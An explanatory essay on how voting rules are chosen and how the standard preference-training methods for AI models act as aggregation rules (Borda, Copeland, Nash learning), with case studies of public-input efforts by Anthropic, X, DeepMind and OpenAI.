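Barbera and Jackson give a real example of a threshold that voters could change with a smaller share of the vote than the threshold itself required. A California school district needed the approval of two thirds of its voters to issue bonds to pay for buildings. But the requirement was in the state constitution, which a simple majority of voters across the state could amend.

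Education Week (2000) reported that of the 776 school bonds put to local votes since 1986, 40% had won a majority but not the required two thirds, and only 6% had failed to win a majority. Proposition 26, which would have reduced the requirement to a simple majority, failed in March 2000 with 48.8% of the vote. That November, Proposition 39 proposed a 55% requirement and new rules to hold schools accountable for their spending. It passed with 53.4%, which is less than school bonds needed under either the old threshold or the new one.

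Barbera and Jackson call this arrangement "inherently unstable", a stronger claim than their theorem supports. If the median voter had preferred a two-thirds threshold, no other threshold could have won a majority, and the rule would have lasted. In fact, the rule beat one alternative and lost to another eight months later. But the two electorates were different, and *Education Week* notes that a contested presidential primary in March had brought out many Republicans, who tended to be sceptical of government spending.

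The change probably helped schools borrow. According to Ballotpedia (2020), voters approved an average of 75% of local school bond measures from 2008, compared with about 54% in the earlier period. The economy and the size of the requests also changed, so the lower threshold may not explain the whole difference.

### A vote among voting theorists

Experts could perhaps settle the matter by agreeing on the best rule. In the summer of 2010, specialists in voting procedures met at a château in Normandy and tried to agree on which rule their town should use to elect its mayor. *And the loser is... Plurality Voting* (Laslier, 2011) reports that they wrote 18 rules on a board and that 22 specialists voted. Approval voting won with 15 approvals, ahead of ranked-choice voting with 10 and the Copeland rule with 9. The Borda count got 4, and plurality got none.

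They held the vote by approval voting. William Zwicker, who suggested it, was surprised that nobody objected. William Gehrlein, another participant, said that approval voting was the clear winner "when voting is done by Approval Voting". Nicolaus Tideman thought approval voting was a reasonable way to measure general support, but he would have wanted more time and a full ranking of the rules before calling any of them the best.

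Judging by the ballots, approval voting would probably also have won head-to-head votes against ranked-choice voting and the Copeland rule, so its victory wasn't simply a product of the method. Eight people approved of approval voting but not of ranked-choice voting, and three did the reverse. The other 11 approved of both or neither. If everyone voted sincerely, ranked-choice voting would have needed at least nine of those 11 to win a majority against approval voting. The Copeland rule would have needed ten of the remaining 12.

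Plurality's zero approvals are harder to interpret. Zwicker approved many rules partly because that was the best way to make plurality look bad. Dan Felsenthal approved only two rules but also wrote down a full ranking, in which plurality came 14th and approval voting 16th. A voter can leave two rules unmarked for very different reasons, and an approval ballot doesn't record the difference.

Laslier acknowledges other weaknesses. Some participants imagined a whole town voting, and others a city council. The participants improvised the list of rules and had little time to think, and several could not remember afterwards what they had approved. The haste also helped, because few people could work out how to vote strategically. A repeat would not have that advantage, because the result is now known.

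The theorists also disagreed about what a voting rule is for. Moshé Machover held that majority rule should govern the choice of a voting rule, so he approved only rules that elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Laslier would sometimes let a minority with strong preferences prevail over a nearly indifferent majority. More expertise is unlikely to resolve this disagreement.

### Letting the ballots pick the rule

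A group can also choose its rule by formula. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong et al., 2025) proposes a method called Aggregation by Consistency. Somebody first draws up a list of acceptable rules. The method then splits the voters at random into two groups, applies each rule to both groups, and measures how much the two resulting rankings disagree. It repeats this over many splits and picks the rule with the least disagreement on average.

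The method measures disagreement between two rankings by adding one point for each pair of options they put in opposite orders, and half a point for each pair that either ranking has tied. Suppose 300 voters rank three options, with 100 each voting ABC, ACB and BCA. Plurality gives A 200 votes, B 100 and C none, so both halves of a random split will almost always produce the same ranking. A "veto" rule, which ranks options by how few voters put them last, produces a three-way tie. Each option is last on 100 ballots, so chance decides the order in each half. The method picks plurality because the useful information on these ballots is in the first choices.

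On the original 100 ballots, with A, B and C, the average disagreement would be about 0.8 of a point for plurality, 0.4 for the Borda count and 0.1 for the Copeland rule. The method would therefore choose Copeland, and B would win. Copeland would be chosen because most head-to-head margins are large enough to show up in both halves, not because B is a good compromise.

Berker and colleagues prove that the method has some sensible properties. If every voter's ranking is reversed, the method switches to the mirror-image rule, for example from plurality to veto. If only the first choices mean anything and the rest of each ranking is evenly scrambled, the method picks plurality once there are enough ballots. No method that chooses a rule by adding up voters' satisfaction with the result can guarantee that it will pick plurality in this case. If every rule on the list elects the Condorcet winner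 when there is one, then choosing a rule by this method and applying it also elects that winner.

But moving an option up some ballots can hurt it, because the method may switch to a different rule under which the option does worse. Berker and colleagues prove that this can happen under any method that treats voters alike and has the mirror-image property. They also show that finding the most consistent points system can be computationally hard, so their program samples a limited number of splits and searches for a good answer.

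They tried the program on real data, including 25 ranked-choice elections in American cities. In 21 of these, at least one rule gave no disagreement, but it was not always the same rule. In some elections, ranked-choice voting was the least consistent. By the same test, Formula One's points system for drivers became more consistent after each of its two changes, in 2003 and 2010.

Consistency matters most when the voters are a small sample of the people whose opinions count. If a different set of referees would have funded different research projects, the result depends too much on luck. Berker and colleagues make the same argument about the annotators who help train AI models. Consistency matters less in a city election, where everybody who wanted to vote has done so.

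Consistency also doesn't measure fairness between groups. If the same 60% of voters always outvote the other 40%, two random halves will nearly always agree, however badly the minority does. The method doesn't prevent strategic voting either. It takes the ballots as given, but voters who know about the method may change what they write.

The method makes it harder for a powerful person to pick a convenient rule after seeing the votes. But a group still has to agree to use the method, and agree on the list of rules and the measure of disagreement. Voters who knew the ballots could work out whom each list would favour.

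### Where can the first rule come from?

Buchanan and Tullock proposed that a group choose its voting rule early and unanimously. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person weighing the harm that others' decisions could do to them against the effort of reaching agreement. The more people who must agree to a decision, the less often others will impose something harmful on that person, and under unanimity it never happens. But reaching agreement also takes more effort, which rises steeply near unanimity because anyone can hold out for a better deal. The person wants the threshold that minimizes the harm and effort combined. It will be close to unanimity for decisions that could take away people's property, and lower for most ordinary ones.

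People who don't yet know which side they will be on could all agree to let some later decisions pass without unanimous consent. Essential Scholars (2023) describes such unanimous agreement as Buchanan's ideal for every constitutional rule. Barbera and Jackson object that it avoids the original question, since unanimity is itself a rule that somebody has to choose. Unanimity also favours the existing arrangement, because one person can block any change. Buchanan and Tullock's own point about holdouts applies to the founding agreement as much as to later decisions. Rae (1975) goes further and argues that government by universal consent is logically impossible.

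Choosing early still makes agreement easier, but only if everyone faces much the same uncertainty. In Barbera and Jackson's model, people with equal chances of wanting change all favour simple majority. In their group of ten, nobody knows for certain how they will vote, yet the two camps want very different thresholds. Political parties are usually in that position, since they can't predict every election but know roughly how large they are. Barbera and Jackson also note that even a rule chosen before people knew anything about their own leanings would survive only if it was self-stable once they found out.

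A higher threshold for amendments helps with that later problem, but it can't be used to choose the first rule. It protects whatever rule is already in place, including a bad one. Somebody must also choose the amendment threshold, which raises the question of what majority should be able to change it, and the same question applies to that majority. Barbera and Jackson avoid this regress by assuming that the same threshold applies at every higher level. In practice, the protection also depends on who interprets the rules. US Senate majorities, for example, have set precedents that get around the written text.

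An outside authority can supply the first rule, and this is the only one of these solutions that doesn't require the group to agree on a procedure beforehand. British Columbia's legislature did this for its citizens' assembly when it fixed the terms of the referendum in advance. But the authority may have interests of its own, and its power to decide comes from earlier rules that somebody else made. If one traces those rules back far enough, they rest on people having gone along with something rather than on a vote. The theorists in Normandy had no authority over one another. They could start voting because one of them suggested a method and nobody objected, which was easy when no town was going to use the result.

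## Which aggregation rule does AI preference training apply today, and who picked it?

The rule that combines annotators' preferences in AI training also came into use without a vote. Engineers adopted it to estimate quality from noisy data, but with enough data it ranks a model's possible answers as a Borda count would. One common step in preparing the data changes the resulting ranking to that of the Copeland rule.

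### From comparisons to scores

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard procedure. Once annotators have compared pairs of answers, engineers fit the reward model, which gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). They assume that the scores determine how often people prefer one answer to another, using a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

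chance that y beats y′ = 1 / (1 + e^(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

The chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% with a lead of one point, and 88% with a lead of two. This formula is still the most common basis for a reward model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

To fit the scores, engineers make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. This is the same as minimising a total "loss", to which each comparison adds

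log(1 + e^(score of rejected answer − score of chosen answer))

A comparison adds almost nothing if the chosen answer already scores far above the rejected one, and a lot if it scores far below.

Finally, engineers train the language model to maximize the score of its answers minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, the probability of each answer is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with a loss of the same form as the reward model's.

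### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose that engineers have unlimited comparisons for one prompt, and that each answer can have any score. Define an answer's Borda score as the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. If all rivals are equally likely, this is the ordinary Borda total divided by the highest total possible. The proof that the reward model ranks answers by this score is short:

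1. At the best fit, a tiny change to any one score cannot reduce the loss. Setting the derivative to zero shows that each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score.
2. An answer's average predicted win rate against a given pool of rivals rises whenever its own score rises.
3. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward score, and the reverse.

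For example, suppose that 55 annotators rank three answers ABC and 45 rank them BCA. If the three answers turn up equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Share preferring it to A | To B | To C | Borda score | Fitted reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

B comes first, although 55 of the 100 annotators like A best. Because a single set of scores has to fit all three comparisons at once, the reward model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. The last step of training widens B's lead. If the starting model gives each answer equally often, the trained model gives B 55% of the time when β is 1 and 93% when β is 5.

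If engineers first reduce each pair to its majority label, A always beats B and C in the resulting data, and B always beats C, so A comes first. This data-cleaning step changes the winner even though the annotators' opinions are the same as before. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting the reward model to majority labels produces the Copeland rule.

Neither result is obviously wrong. A majority ranks A first and everyone else ranks it last, while nobody ranks B last. The Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and its critics say it therefore rewards blandness.

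AI projects differ in how they combine preference labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects keep the majority label and discard the minority's as noise. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, recommend using majority labels because this guarantees that a Condorcet winner comes first. But they also say that each comparison usually gets at most one label. They argue that standard training then finds the Condorcet winner anyway, since a single label counts as a unanimous majority.

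That is true of the labels but not of the people behind them. If a different random annotator judges each pair in the example, A wins both its comparisons 30% of the time and B wins both of its 45% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. B is still the most likely winner. A real reward model learns from many similar prompts, which probably averages the single labels and moves the result back towards the Borda count.

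*Differential Voting* (2026) nevertheless classifies the standard loss as a form of majority rule. This is correct with only two answers, but with three the loss can override a majority, as it does for A and B.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, under their assumptions, the standard method of training a model on pooled labels has the same effect on each person's welfare as settling every question by picking an annotator at random and copying that person's choice. Like the Borda result, this follows from the matching of average win rates. It holds for a model that chooses between two answers with the predicted probabilities, but not for one that always gives the top-scoring answer.

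In the comparison with a random annotator, someone who supplies twice as many labels is twice as likely to be the one the model copies. Whoever recruits the annotators therefore decides how much each group counts. Conitzer and colleagues list Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the services researchers have used to recruit annotators, and think recruitment deserves much more discussion.

### Near-duplicates and missing distinctions

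In the example, B wins only because of C. If the language model had not written C, annotators would have compared A with B, and A would have won 55 to 45. C comes directly after B in every ranking, so it works like the slightly worse copy that electors at the French Academy could have nominated to help their favourite under Borda's method.

The result also depends on how often C appears among the sampled answers. Language models tend to write the same few answers in many wordings, and each wording counts as another rival. If annotators treat rewordings alike, B comes first when versions of C make up more than a tenth of the sample, and A comes first when they make up less. The mix of answers a model produces can therefore determine the winner even when every annotator's opinion stays the same. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that the winner also depends on the sample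 when majority preferences form a cycle.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives a formal test for near-duplicates: adding an answer almost identical to an existing one should barely change any score. Standard fitting fails this test. A modified version weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so ten wordings of A share roughly the weight of one. This version passes if annotators' preferences change only gradually between similar answers. Engineers still have to decide which answers count as close. For example, they must decide whether a polite refusal and a curt one are the same answer, and the choice can affect the scores.

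Another problem is that a real reward model can't score each answer independently. It calculates scores from features of the text, so a change that raises one answer's score also changes the scores of others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model could detect only length. If annotators usually preferred longer answers, it would score a long wrong answer above a short correct one, even if every annotator had chosen the short one. A Borda count can never overrule a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a reward model can do so whenever its score is a weighted sum of fixed features, under the standard loss and many others. Halpern and colleagues add that later work extended the result to more flexible reward models.

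More detail doesn't always help, though. In Condorcet's circle, each of the three answers beats the next by two to one. The formula predicts a two-thirds majority only when one answer leads by about 0.69 points, so the scores would have to fall by 0.69 three times and end up where they started, which is impossible. If a cruder reward model can't distinguish the first answer from the third, their combined votes against the second split evenly and the contradiction disappears, but the model loses real information. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows how greater detail reduces the error from lost information but can increase the error from contradictory preferences. In its tests on three sets of real preferences, a medium level of detail often gave the smallest total error.

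### The alternatives

Researchers have proposed several ways to replace or adjust the standard method. They would treat the 100 annotators in the example differently:

| Approach | Answer in the example | What it offers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels (Borda) | B | Broadly acceptable answers | Depends on which other answers are in the sample |
| Majority labels (Copeland) | A | Picks a Condorcet winner if there is one | Ignores the size of each majority |
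| Nash learning | A | Same, and mixes answers if majorities run in a circle | A narrow majority can get everything |
| Maximin | B, if all feel equally strongly | Protects the worst-off | A few people can hold back everyone else |
| Personalised models | A for 55 people, B for 45 | Nobody is outvoted | Can't settle decisions that affect other people |

Nash learning doesn't give each answer a single score. Engineers train a language model against versions of itself, and it does well when annotators would prefer its answer to its opponent's. The goal is a model that no other model can beat more than half the time. Before any penalty for drift, the ideal model always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. In Condorcet's circle, it gives each of the three answers a third of the time. Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025)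 proposes it as a goal for AI training. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the lottery, but near copies can.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how far each approach can fall short of the best possible average satisfaction. Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and an annotator who rates one answer 1 and another 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. By the paper's formulas, no rule that uses only these comparisons can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average, and the Borda count can't guarantee more than about 29%. Nash learning approaches the best possible guarantee as annotators' choices become more precise.

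*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives a formula that guarantees the Copeland rule at least about 20% in the same case. Copeland isn't necessarily worse than Borda, because its 20% is a minimum and Borda's 29% is a maximum. All these figures describe populations that theorists construct to make a rule fail, so they are a poor guide to a typical group of annotators.

Maximin training tries to make the least satisfied person or group as satisfied as possible. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a softer version, which maximises average satisfaction while keeping everybody above a chosen floor. They used 2,387 annotators' preferences over chatbot answers. Under the standard method, some of these people would have been worse off than with a model that chose at random. A floor prevented this, but average satisfaction fell as the floor rose. Most of the decline came from protecting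 a small number of people.

This kind of protection also requires better data. If annotators split evenly between two answers, they might all be indifferent, or each half might strongly prefer its choice. One comparison from each annotator cannot distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough, under certain assumptions about preferences.

Personalised models avoid much of the conflict by learning each user's tastes from a few choices. This seems sensible for tone or length, but it could reinforce people's existing views and narrow what they read. It also does not help when a system makes one decision for many people, such as who should receive a donated kidney.

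### Do the rules disagree on real data?

The choice of rule would matter less if the rules usually gave the same result, and there is some evidence that they do. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compares five versions of a small language model, including versions trained on different panels of annotators. The Borda count, the Copeland rule, the Bradley-Terry formula and two other methods all rank the five in the same order.

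But rules are more likely to agree on five models than on thousands of individual answers, because each model's result combines many comparisons and disagreements about particular prompts can cancel out. The best model in this test also led by a clear margin, and reasonable rules seldom pick different winners in that case.

Evidence about individual answers suggests the opposite. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. Raters of the same answer disagreed in 85.3% of cases, counting even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree" as disagreement. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about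 53% more than using the majority's rating did.

The aggregation rule may not be the only cause of such a large effect. Keeping every rating also gave the models more data, with 5,475 ratings compared with at most one for each of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs under majority vote. The experiment measured the models' toxicity, not how well they reflected what the raters wanted.

In theory, circles should be common. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three annotators, the chance of at least one circle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. But a circle among poor answers doesn't harm a good one, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that circles and a Condorcet winner can coexist.

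Wojtowicz and colleagues found that, on kidney allocation and food donations, people mostly agreed about which considerations counted in favour of an option but disagreed about how much each one counted. People often wanted opposite things when the subject was chatbot answers or whom a self-driving car should save, so the choice of aggregation rule probably matters more there.

A direct test would count how often the Borda and Copeland rules choose different answers to the same prompt. Much of the public data can't be used for this test, which needs several annotators per prompt. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), two widely used collections, Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers and a more diverse set called PRISM, have only one. The paper's own collection, Community Alignment, has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators each, which would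 be enough to start.

### Where the default came from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the method in 1929 to rate players in tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did others later. It assumes that each player has one true strength and that upsets are partly luck, which is reasonable for a tournament. When engineers apply the same formula to annotators, they treat one person's preference for a different answer much like an upset in a chess match, as partly luck.

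Halpern and colleagues trace the link with the Borda count to several earlier works, including a 2009 article on Zermelo's method. The link was therefore in print well before researchers began training language models on human preferences, in papers from around 2019 and 2020. Anand Siththaranjan and two colleagues restated it for AI training several years after those papers.

*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) describes how several influential early language-model projects also simplified their data. They asked annotators for graded judgments, then reduced these to two or three categories before fitting the reward model. This discarded information about how strongly annotators felt, which some of the alternative rules would need.

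Few of the people involved seem to have thought of this as choosing a voting rule. Nathan Lambert, who works on preference training, later admitted in Interconnects' *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment* to having "no idea" at the time that fields such as social choice theory existed. Lambert learned of them through an invitation to a workshop in December 2023, and went on to co-write the paper by Conitzer and colleagues. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, say that many machine-learning systems still combine preferences without anyone examining whether the method is fair.

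Developers compare methods, but they can do so without asking whose preferences should prevail. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of human comparisons, used a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss because it had worked better than two other variants in earlier tests. Better test results are a good reason to choose a method when annotators share a standard and sometimes misapply it, as when they check whether an answer followed instructions. They don't explain why B should beat A when 55 people want A and 45 want B. A developer could defend that result by arguing that a product for millions of people should avoid answers that many of them dislike, but that would be an argument about fairness, which better predictions can't settle.

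### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers can also get comparisons from AI models. In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model applies them. Conitzer and colleagues describe two stages. In the first, a program repeatedly draws a principle from the list and prompts the model to revise its answer to fit that principle. In the second, a separate model receives some of the principles and two answers, and judges which is better. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become training data for a reward model.

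Both stages involve aggregation. In the first, if the program draws each principle with equal probability, each revision follows one principle and ignores the rest, like a lottery that picks one voter to decide. A list with three principles about harm and one about honesty would use harm principles three times as often as the honesty principle, so adding a reworded copy of a principle would increase its weight. In the second stage, the reward model combines the AI's judgments by the same formula that it uses for people's, so the Borda result still applies with a model as the annotator.

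*HelpSteer3-Preference* describes a newer kind of reward model that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. Developers can combine such models with human labels and written principles in many ways, and the weight they give each one is part of the aggregation rule. The published methods do not show how much weight each has in the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

Written principles make some choices easier to see, because outsiders can read a published list and object to it. But the Anthropic researchers who wrote the first list said they chose its principles "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. A list also leaves conflicts between its principles unresolved. If one principle favours a frank answer and another a cautious one, the model that judges the answers has to weigh them, in a way that depends on its own earlier training.

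## When AI developers asked the public, who chose how the answers were combined?

In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic had members of the public, instead of its own researchers, write the principles for Constitutional AI. The participants proposed principles and voted on them, but the researchers chose the formula for selecting which ones the model would follow. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the social network X have also collected judgments from large numbers of people, and each chose how to combine those judgments.

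### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic ran the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which had been testing ways for the public to influence AI development. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, aiming for a representative mix of ages, genders, incomes and regions. The team screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

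Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed statements that were repetitive, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. The moderators counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant, because no written principle could give the model a way to do it. The organisers therefore used their own judgment to exclude most statements before applying any formula, though some of these were only repeats or nonsense.

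Polis sorts participants into groups according to how similarly they vote. In this case it found two groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers then ranked the statements by a score called group-aware consensus:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

With more groups, the formula multiplies all of their shares together. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Suppose there are 70 people in one group and 30 in the other, and they vote on three statements:

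| Statement | Agree, group of 70 | Agree, group of 30 | Agree, everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| Y | 60% | 70% | 63% | 0.42 |
| Z | 100% | 40% | 82% | 0.40 |

A simple count of votes puts Z first and Y last, but the score puts Y first because the smaller group has as much influence as the larger one. If the software had treated all 100 people as a single group, the score would have been the overall share that agreed, and Z would have won. The result therefore depends on how the software groups people as well as how they vote.

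Huang and colleagues chose this score to protect against a "tyranny of the majority". They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, matching the number in Anthropic's own constitution, to make training likely to work and the two resulting models comparable. The lowest score included was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% agreement in each. The researchers acknowledge that they could have set another cut-off, or kept every statement and given higher-scoring ones more weight in training.

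They also merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it. Anthropic's own list had no such safeguard, and the word "harmless" appeared in it six times.

Every principle that got in had the support of a large majority, but a large majority was not enough if the other group disagreed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, is therefore half right when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. A minority also can't get principles of its own under this scoring. If all 30 people in the smaller group want a principle and all 70 in the larger one reject it, the principle scores zero.

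Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object that the process "provides no formal guarantees" and ignores established results in social choice theory. They suggest treating the choice of a constitution as an election with many winners and values as the candidates. Under a proportional rule, a united group with 30% of the voters could fill about 28 of the 95 places. This would represent the minority better but could produce a constitution whose principles contradict one another. Huang and colleagues concede that they already left the model to resolve such conflicts.

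They also concede that their choices could have affected how well the constitution represented the public. In their defence, they say they used a numerical score to limit their own discretion, had several people do the manual steps independently, and published the votes and code. Anyone can therefore rerun the selection with a different rule. Participants also disagreed fairly little, with a median gap of 75 percentage points between "agree" and "disagree" votes. Many rules would probably have accepted the most popular statements, but that doesn't help a minority on the statements that did divide people, the lowest of which scored 0.04.

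The researchers trained two models that were identical except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. The two lists of principles shared about half of their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. Anthropic kept its own list for its products, though it added a principle on disability rights from the exercise when it trained Claude 3.

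### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, also rewards agreement across groups when it decides which notes to attach to posts. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate how helpful those notes are. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, call the idea behind such systems the "bridging hypothesis": a statement represents the public if people who otherwise have little in common endorse it.

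The company's researchers published the basic method in 2022. A program fits the volunteers' ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

The program estimates each rater's position from their past ratings, so nobody has to declare their politics. If only people on one side like a note, the program attributes most of their support to the note's slant. X shows a note only if its helpfulness, the support that slant doesn't explain, is high enough.

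This can give a different result from the score that Anthropic used. Suppose X, Y and Z in the table are notes, the two groups sit at opposite ends of the scale, and all raters are equally lenient. Without the program's further adjustments, notes are then ranked by the midpoint between their two levels of support, which is 55% for X, 65% for Y and 70% for Z. Z comes first, whereas group-aware consensus favours Y, because weak support in one group lowers a note's score more when the shares are multiplied than when they are averaged. People who want a rule that rewards agreement across groups have to decide how much one group's enthusiasm can make up for another's doubts.

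The volunteers write and rate the notes, but the company sets the formula and the threshold. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) credits these methods with practical success and cites research in which notes reduced engagement with misinformation and slowed its spread. It adds that the methods lack formal guarantees. An accurate note can also fail to appear because one side keeps rating it unhelpful, which is a serious problem when the purpose is to correct errors.

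### The Habermas Machine

Both of those systems select from statements that people have written. Google DeepMind instead used language models to write statements that a whole group might accept, in a study published in *Science* in 2024. It named the system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who has written about how people reach agreement through discussion. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, most of them recruited online. For one test, the Sortition Foundation, which selects members for citizens' assemblies, recruited about 200 people to represent the UK population.

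*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to pick a winning statement. The members then rank several such winners themselves, criticise the one that comes first, and rank a set of revised statements.

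Both the simulated and real elections used the Schulze method, as Chooi and colleagues confirm. Debian uses the same Condorcet method. The system ran four simulated elections, each with 16 drafts, to produce the four statements that members ranked. Predicted votes therefore eliminated 60 of the 64 drafts before anyone in the group saw them.

The researchers chose the method, partly because adding near copies of a draft should not change the winner. An earlier version of the system instead combined predicted satisfaction scores, using formulas that ranged from weighting everyone equally to considering only the least satisfied person. Tessler and colleagues warn that combining such scores may reward people who exaggerate.

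*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56% of participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and that groups were less divided after using it. Participants' rankings also helped train the system's models, but the study did not set rules for a public chatbot.

Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method is poorly suited to finding common ground because it lets a bare majority override everyone else. In their example, a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. Voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insulting one. The Schulze method then selects the insulting statement, no matter how many neutral ones there are.

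Their alternative lets any group block a statement if its members all rank enough of the other statements above it. The smaller the group, the more statements its members must prefer. A group with 30% of the voters must prefer more than 70% of the statements, and a group with 2% must prefer more than 98%. If 100 people were voting in the example, any two who preferred all 99 neutral drafts could block the insult. At least one statement always survives every possible veto. The economist Hervé Moulin introduced this idea, called the proportional veto core, in 1981.

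In tests with preferences that ChatGPT simulated, the Schulze method and plurality sometimes chose statements that sizeable groups would have blocked. Real groups might disagree in less extreme ways. The guarantee also depends on which drafts the language model tends to write. If it wrote mostly insults, a small group could no longer block an insult by preferring the few neutral drafts. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would need to find the source of the drafts broadly acceptable, so somebody still has to choose that source.

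Tessler and colleagues at DeepMind can reply that, in their experiments, the first group statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. Chooi and colleagues answer that these results are averages, which don't guarantee protection for the minority in any particular group. Tessler and colleagues also see it as an advantage that the system's operators can replace its voting rule with one that amplifies minorities. This makes the rule easy to inspect and change, but whoever runs the system still chooses it.

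Other critics question whether consensus should be the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that Habermas never said people should organise discussion to produce consensus. On this view, a better voting rule would still serve the wrong purpose.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI used public input to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, but had no fixed formula for turning people's answers into changes. A pilot with about 1,000 people influenced the version announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later, larger exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their opinions in their own languages.

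OpenAI selected prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. Each participant saw 5 to 20 of them, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% figure partly reflects how this model interpreted the Model Spec, which can be read in more than one way.

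The company turned these gaps into proposals in two ways. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes to the Model Spec, and kept those that brought GPT-5's rankings closer to the participants'. This test tends to favour what most participants want, even if a minority strongly objects. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. For instance, the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

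OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the reviewers accepted a clarification allowing political content written for a broad or unspecified audience. Despite substantial support from participants, they refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of mass targeting. They also put off a decision on allowing erotica for consenting adults.

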